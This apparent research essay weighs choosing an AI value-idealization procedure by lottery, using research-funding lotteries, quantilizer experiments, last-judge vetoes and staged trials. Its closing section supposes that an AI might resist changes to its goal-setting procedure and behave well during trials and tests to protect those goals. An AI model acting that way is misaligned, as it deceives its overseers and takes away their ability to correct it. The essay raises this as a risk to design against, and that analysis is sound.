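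Carey tested quantilizers on three simple computer tasks, each with a misleading score. In one, a pinball game, a player could run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. On all three tasks, quantilizers did better by the designer's real standard than systems trained to maximize the score. But they clearly beat imitation of human players, the base they drew from, on only one task and did somewhat worse on the other two. When the score is known to be misleading, the experiments support drawing from the better candidates over taking the top scorer. They give less reason to think that selecting by such a score improves on the base.

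*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doesn't expect quantilizers to be worth using, because they would restrict an AI's planning everywhere and make it much less useful. The loss of usefulness is smaller when the restriction applies to only one choice. A single draw also avoids the poor behavior of quantilizers in repeated games, a weakness MIRI mentions. Picking once from the top tenth allows an expected harm up to 10 times that of the base, and picking twice in a row allows up to 100 times, because the factors multiply.

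Whether to draw or choose therefore depends on which mistake is more likely. If the choosers think their risk estimates are rough but honest, they should choose the procedure they rate safest. If they suspect that somebody designed a candidate to beat the test, or that they are favouring their own values and calling that safety, a draw limits the harm either problem can do.

### Combining the survivors, or waiting

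The choosers could run all 42 surviving procedures instead of drawing one, and let the AI act only on recommendations that more than half of them share. On these numbers, that would be much safer than a draw. Two catastrophic procedures could not form a majority, and neither could the 20 that got through a blind spot, because the 40 acceptable ones would outnumber them.

But the acceptable procedures may not agree on much. If small differences such as the order of the arguments lead them to opposite values, as happened to Nadia, few recommendations will win a majority and the AI will do very little. The choosers might then be tempted to let it follow whichever recommendation has the most support. If the 40 acceptable procedures split into ten groups of four while the 20 catastrophic ones all recommended the same thing, the catastrophic recommendation would win. In the Colombian study, models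 that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average, which suggests how the catastrophic procedures could come to agree.

A majority rule is also worse than a draw if most procedures in the pool are catastrophic. With the very strict bar and the blind spot, the pool contains 20 catastrophic procedures and four acceptable ones. A draw would avoid disaster one time in six, but a majority vote might never avoid it.

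The choosers could instead wait and improve the filter. Raising the catch rate from 90 to 99 per cent, at the same pass rate, would cut the risk of a catastrophic draw by about four percentage points, with or without the 5 per cent chance of a blind spot. If each year of delay carried a 1 per cent risk of some other disaster, such as a rival deploying an AI with no filter, it would be worth waiting up to about four years for that improvement. At 5 per cent a year, even a one-year delay would add more risk than the better filter would remove.

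## Checking the drawn procedure and allowing for reversal

If the choosers draw a procedure instead of waiting, the losers have to believe that nobody rigged the draw. Somebody should also examine the drawn procedure closely before the AI acts on it. Funders have handled the first problem rather well and have had much less need to handle the second.

### Holding a draw that losers can trust

Knoke describes how the Volkswagen Foundation drew lots from a physical drum while its legal adviser supervised. The drum was a bingo set bought online, according to *The experimental research funder's handbook*, a Research on Research Institute guide that compares four funders' draws.

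The Austrian Science Fund runs its draw live at a board meeting, using a short computer program. The members see only each project's number and title, and they learn the applicants' names after approving the result. In the first round, 31 proposals competed for 12 grants, and the staff had paper slips ready in case the software failed. One board member who still opposed randomisation called the procedure "really excellent". The Health Research Council of New Zealand splits the job between two people. A senior manager generates random numbers for the applications, and the chief financial officer, who has no part in assessing them, generates random numbers for the places in the ranking. They then match the two lists. Neither can control the order alone, as long as neither sees the other's numbers first.

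A draw may be fair and still fail to convince people. In the 2011 Swiss parliamentary election, two candidates from the same party in the canton of Ticino each won 23,979 votes. Officials picked Monica Duca Widmer by computer, with the public excluded, according to Année Politique Suisse's *Kanton Tessin Nationalratswahlen 2011*. Several citizens challenged the result, and the Federal Supreme Court ordered a new draw, by hand and in public. The other candidate, Marco Romano, won it, according to *Égalité des voix* on ch.ch, the Swiss authorities' information site. The site's English page, *Who wins if two candidates get the same number of votes*, says that candidates and parties may attend such draws and that electronic draws are not allowed. The SNSF cites a 2011 ruling by the same court, probably this one, as requiring a transparent and credible procedure, but the SNSF says that funders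 may draw lots electronically.

The Alexander von Humboldt Foundation in Germany did not tell applicants that it might draw lots, so they could not check any draw it held. In one round its committees approved 149 fellowships, could not decide among 33 more and chose 17 of those at random, according to Research Professional News' *Alexander von Humboldt Foundation adopted randomised process for whittling down applications*.

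Rivals choosing an idealization procedure would have good reason to prefer a physical lottery drum. They may distrust one another's software, and they should distrust a random number generated by the AI that will act on the result. They would also need to publish the list of procedures and the odds beforehand, so that nobody could improve a procedure's chances by adding near copies of it just before the draw. They should also agree in advance on what would invalidate a draw. If ten procedures have equal odds, a party that can get the first draw annulled whenever it loses raises its procedure's overall chance from 10 to 19 per cent.

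### Appeals and failed projects

The SNSF tells applicants when a draw decided their case, so the losers could complain. It is unclear whether any has challenged a draw in court. According to the handbook, no applicant objected to the use of lots as such during the Swiss pilot.

According to SNSF guidance, applicants have 30 days to appeal to the Federal Administrative Court, and they bear the costs if they lose. The court checks whether the foundation obeyed the law, got the relevant facts right and explained its reasons, but it does not reassess the science. An applicant might therefore win by complaining that somebody had tampered with the capsules, but probably not by arguing that the losing proposal was better than the winning one.

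The Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *SNSF Starting Grant-Beitrag* (2025) concerns an ordinary review. A blockchain security researcher said that the reviewers knew too little about his field and had wrongly doubted his skill in machine learning. The court upheld the refusal of his grant. It generally defers to the foundation on scientific quality, but it reviews procedural faults without that deference.

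The applicant in the Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *Demande de subside Agora* (2023) had already won one appeal. In February 2020 the foundation refused his request for about 200,000 francs for a science communication project. In March 2021 the court sent the case back for a new decision. That November the foundation refused again, partly for new reasons, and he returned to court.

An appeal of this kind protects applicants from a badly run competition, but it does not test whether the winner is any good. An appeals body for idealization procedures that followed the same rules could confirm that the draw was fair, but it would have no power to object that the chosen procedure was catastrophic.

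When a drawn project fails, the funder usually accepts it. The Austrian Science Fund treats failure as a reasonable result of taking risks, and asks applicants to explain beforehand what people might learn from it. In more serious cases, a funder may be able to withdraw its support. Innosuisse, the Swiss innovation agency, partly withdrew from a subsidy contract with a company it had not chosen by lottery. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht upheld this in *Innovationsförderung; Teilweiser Rücktritt vom Subventionsvertrag betreffend "Swiss Accelerator"-Projekt* (2025), and the case has since gone to the Federal Supreme Court. A funder can withdraw because it still controls some of the money, but people who have handed decisions to a very capable AI may not control anything comparable.

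### A lottery before the review

Germany's Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education (StIL) has reversed the usual order in its Freiraum programme, which pays up to €400,000 per project for new ideas in university teaching. A lottery decides who may apply, and reviewers then judge the proposals the winners write.

*Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) covers its first three rounds. In 2022 StIL accepted the first 600 proposals to arrive and sent them for review. From 2023 applicants first sent a description of at most 1,500 characters (roughly 250 words), and StIL drew 500 of these by lottery. The applicants drawn had seven weeks to write a full proposal, which two experts and a student reviewed. In 2024 StIL drew 500 of 5,792 eligible entries. Of those 500 applicants, 461 submitted full proposals and 152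 won funding.

The last column of this table follows from the two before it.

| Round | Route to the reviewers | Women among applicants | Women among winners | Winners | Women who won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | First come, first served | 40.8% | 38.0% | 234 | about 89 |
| 2023 | Lottery | 44.7% | 46.6% | 174 | about 81 |
| 2024 | Lottery | 45.1% | 47.4% | 152 | about 72 |

Luebber and colleagues report that women's share of submissions rose by 10 per cent and their share of funded projects by 23 per cent, both in relative terms. But the number of women funded fell, because StIL funded fewer people.

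The lottery may not explain the increase. The 2022 round was a race, which may have favoured people with the free time to write quickly, so replacing it with any slower method might have helped women. StIL also added a second expert reviewer when it introduced the lottery. The probabilities of 4.7 and 4.3 per cent that Luebber and colleagues give for the winners come from tests for a rise only. Testing for a change in either direction would roughly double them, so neither result would meet the usual 5 per cent standard.

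The cost comparison is even rougher. Applicants and their collaborators estimated that they spent about 72 hours on a full proposal and 11 on the short description. Luebber and colleagues used such estimates to put the cost of the 2024 round at €4.2 million, 68 per cent below the €13.1 million they calculated for a competition in which everyone willing to write a full proposal did so. That competition is hypothetical, so the higher figure depends on what applicants said they would have done, and only about 16 per cent of them took part in that survey. The saving could also differ for research grants, because teaching grants are rare and attract heavy demand.

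The study also doesn't show how the lottery affected quality, because Luebber and colleagues had no permission to read the proposals. Reviewers found the proposals about as good as expected, but nobody knows what the other 5,292 applicants would have written. Applicants were split almost evenly between favoring this method and favoring ordinary review, although only a quarter of those who gave a view thought the lottery would improve the quality of funded projects.

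The clearest advantage of the draw is that reviewers have far fewer proposals to read. If the same reviewers had faced 5,792 full proposals instead of 461, each proposal would have received less than a tenth of the attention. Luebber and colleagues suggest using some of the time saved to give each proposal more reviewers, since a reliable judgement needs ten or twelve by some estimates.

This could help a great deal with idealization procedures. Suppose the choosers draw one procedure from the earlier list of 100, of which 20 are catastrophic, examine it, and draw again if it fails. If their examination is as good as the original filter, the risk of ending with a catastrophic procedure is still 4.8 per cent, because the winner is equally likely to be any of the 42 procedures that would pass, whether the examination comes before or after the draw. But the choosers will examine only two or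 three procedures on average, instead of 100. They could spend about 40 times as long on each one for the same total effort, and if that raised the catch rate to 99 per cent with the same pass rate, the risk would fall to 0.5 per cent.

More time will not help examiners who do not recognise a whole class of catastrophes. The examiners will also know that the drawn procedure wins if they approve it. Its sponsor and every rival will know this too, and will know exactly whom to lobby. It may therefore be best to filter the list quickly, draw a winner, and then examine it at length. A badly flawed procedure would have to pass both stages, and lobbyists who knew the winner could influence only the second.

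### The last judge

Yudkowsky proposed a final check of this kind for CEV. A person or group he called the last judge could stop the result but not alter it, as in the yes-or-no report described earlier.

Cederborg, who found the flaw in Bostrom's parliament, argues in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* that such a judge does not make a bad target safe. He discusses a version that gives the off switch to an extrapolated person, the mind that the designers' procedure produces from somebody alive today. The switch might not work, and the designers may have gone ahead only because they trusted it. Reckless people who are sure of their target might remove it. Careful people might also disable it if it kept stopping the launch, they suspected a malfunction, and a rival was about to launch something worse.

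His main argument applies even if the switch works as designed. Suppose the designers want to extrapolate a man called Steve but misunderstand what a human mind is, so they extrapolate something that only partly corresponds to him. The resulting mind is clever enough to realise this. It feels uneasy about overruling a human decision because it did not come from a human being, so it allows the launch even though it dislikes the target. Steve would not have felt that unease, but he also does not see what is wrong with the target, or he would not have joined the project. The AI will not object, because the mistaken definitions help determine its goal.

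The designers might try to prevent this by requiring the extrapolated judge to approve of the procedure that produced it. Cederborg imagines a judge called Dave, who approves of a procedure if and only if it produces Dave. The requirement favours judges like Dave. It also excludes any judge who understands a flaw in the extrapolation, even though that judge would have stopped the launch if the AI's target depended on the same flaw.

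The designers could instead leave Steve as he is and show him the outcome. He may not understand why Bostrom's parliament would give power to the 1 per cent who want to create a hell, but he would recognise the hell. This seems right for the most obvious catastrophes. Cederborg assumes that Steve would fail to use a veto because he cannot see the fault in the target. That is less plausible if somebody shows him what the target leads to. But Steve would need an honest summary of a very complicated future, and he might well approve a world of healthy people who are all devoted to one terrible idea.

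Arguably, a judge who stops some catastrophes is still better than none, and Cederborg does not oppose having one. He compares the judge to a seat belt, which is dangerous only if the driver thinks it makes every crash harmless. He is more doubtful that a judge helps Bill, an ordinary person with no say over how the target treats him. A judge who catches technical faults lets the designers keep trying until the AI works, and a working AI whose goals include hurting Bill may be worse for him than a broken one.

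### What a veto is worth

How much the judge reduces the risk depends on which draws they stop. Suppose that, in the pool of two catastrophic procedures and 40 acceptable ones, the judge stops half the catastrophic draws and none of the acceptable ones. The risk of ending up with a catastrophic procedure then falls from 4.8 to 2.4 per cent. Drawing again after a veto, rather than ending the process, would barely change that figure, because the next draw would very probably be acceptable.

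If the judge also stops half the acceptable draws, what happens after a veto matters much more. When each veto leads to another draw, the risk goes back up to about 4.8 per cent, the same as without a judge. If a veto ends the process instead, the risk stays at 2.4 per cent, but half the time the AI gets no procedure.

Drawing again also lets a judge influence which procedure wins. Suppose ten procedures survive the filter and the judge can veto three draws without giving reasons. The judge can veto each draw until a favourite appears, so the favourite wins if it is among the first four drawn. That gives it a 40 per cent chance instead of 10, and nine vetoes would make it certain to win. One veto is enough to stop a particular procedure from winning, so a judge who shared the secular committee's views could use it to block the procedure that protects the religious woman's faith.

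The judge should therefore have to name a harm from a list that the choosers fixed before the draw, such as killing, torture or the loss of any way to change course, and show where it occurs in the result. A second group could check that the harm is there without saying whether they would like to live in that world, much as the Swiss court checks the foundation's reasons without reassessing the science. Nobody should be able to extend the list later, because a judge who could add grounds after the draw could always find one that applied. In the Agora case, the foundation had to decide again and reached the same result on broader grounds.

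A fixed list will leave out terrible outcomes that nobody foresaw. The judge could keep a veto for those as well, provided that using it ends the process instead of leading to another draw. The judge could not use this veto to help a favourite procedure win, but a judge who preferred the status quo could use it to prevent any change.

### Trial periods and reversal

The choosers could also adopt the drawn procedure in stages. For the first few years, the AI might only give advice based on the procedure's results. It could then take small actions that people can easily undo, and get wider powers only after a favorable review.

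A trial is useful if the harm shows early. Suppose the procedure comes from the pool with a 4.8 per cent risk, and a catastrophic procedure has a one-in-ten chance of visibly going wrong in each year of the trial. Five years would expose about 41 per cent of catastrophic procedures, so five years without visible harm would lower the risk to 2.9 per cent. But if the harm appears only when the AI has wide powers, the risk would still be 4.8 per cent after those five years, though people may feel much safer.

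Serious faults can stay hidden for a long time. Cederborg notes that nobody spotted the problem with the parliament for over a decade, although its design was public. Reviewers may also have become captivated by the procedure's results by the end of the trial. It would therefore help to write down before it starts what would count as failure, and to include reviewers who have lived somewhere the AI's decisions did not reach, if such a place exists.

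Reversal also depends on the AI letting people change the procedure. A different procedure would probably set different goals, and an AI pursuing its present goals would have a reason to prevent that. To protect those goals, it might also behave well throughout the trial, as it might in tests before the draw. People's power to stop the AI therefore has to be one of the limits that apply whichever procedure wins, regardless of what that procedure recommends.

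Even with a cooperative AI, the early stages may be hard to undo. Cederborg and Chi warn that it may be difficult to build sufficiently helpful AI assistants without accidentally locking in a target to some extent. If a government followed the AI's advice for five years before anyone formally adopted the procedure, that advice would already have influenced its laws and choice of officials.

Easy reversal would bring back the problem with free vetoes. Rival governments might accept a draw because none of them could rig it, but a loser who could end the trial and demand another draw would have little reason to accept the first result. The choosers would need to limit the grounds for reversal as strictly as the grounds for a veto. Stricter grounds would make it harder for a loser to overturn the result, but they would also let a slow catastrophe run longer before anybody had the right to stop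 it.
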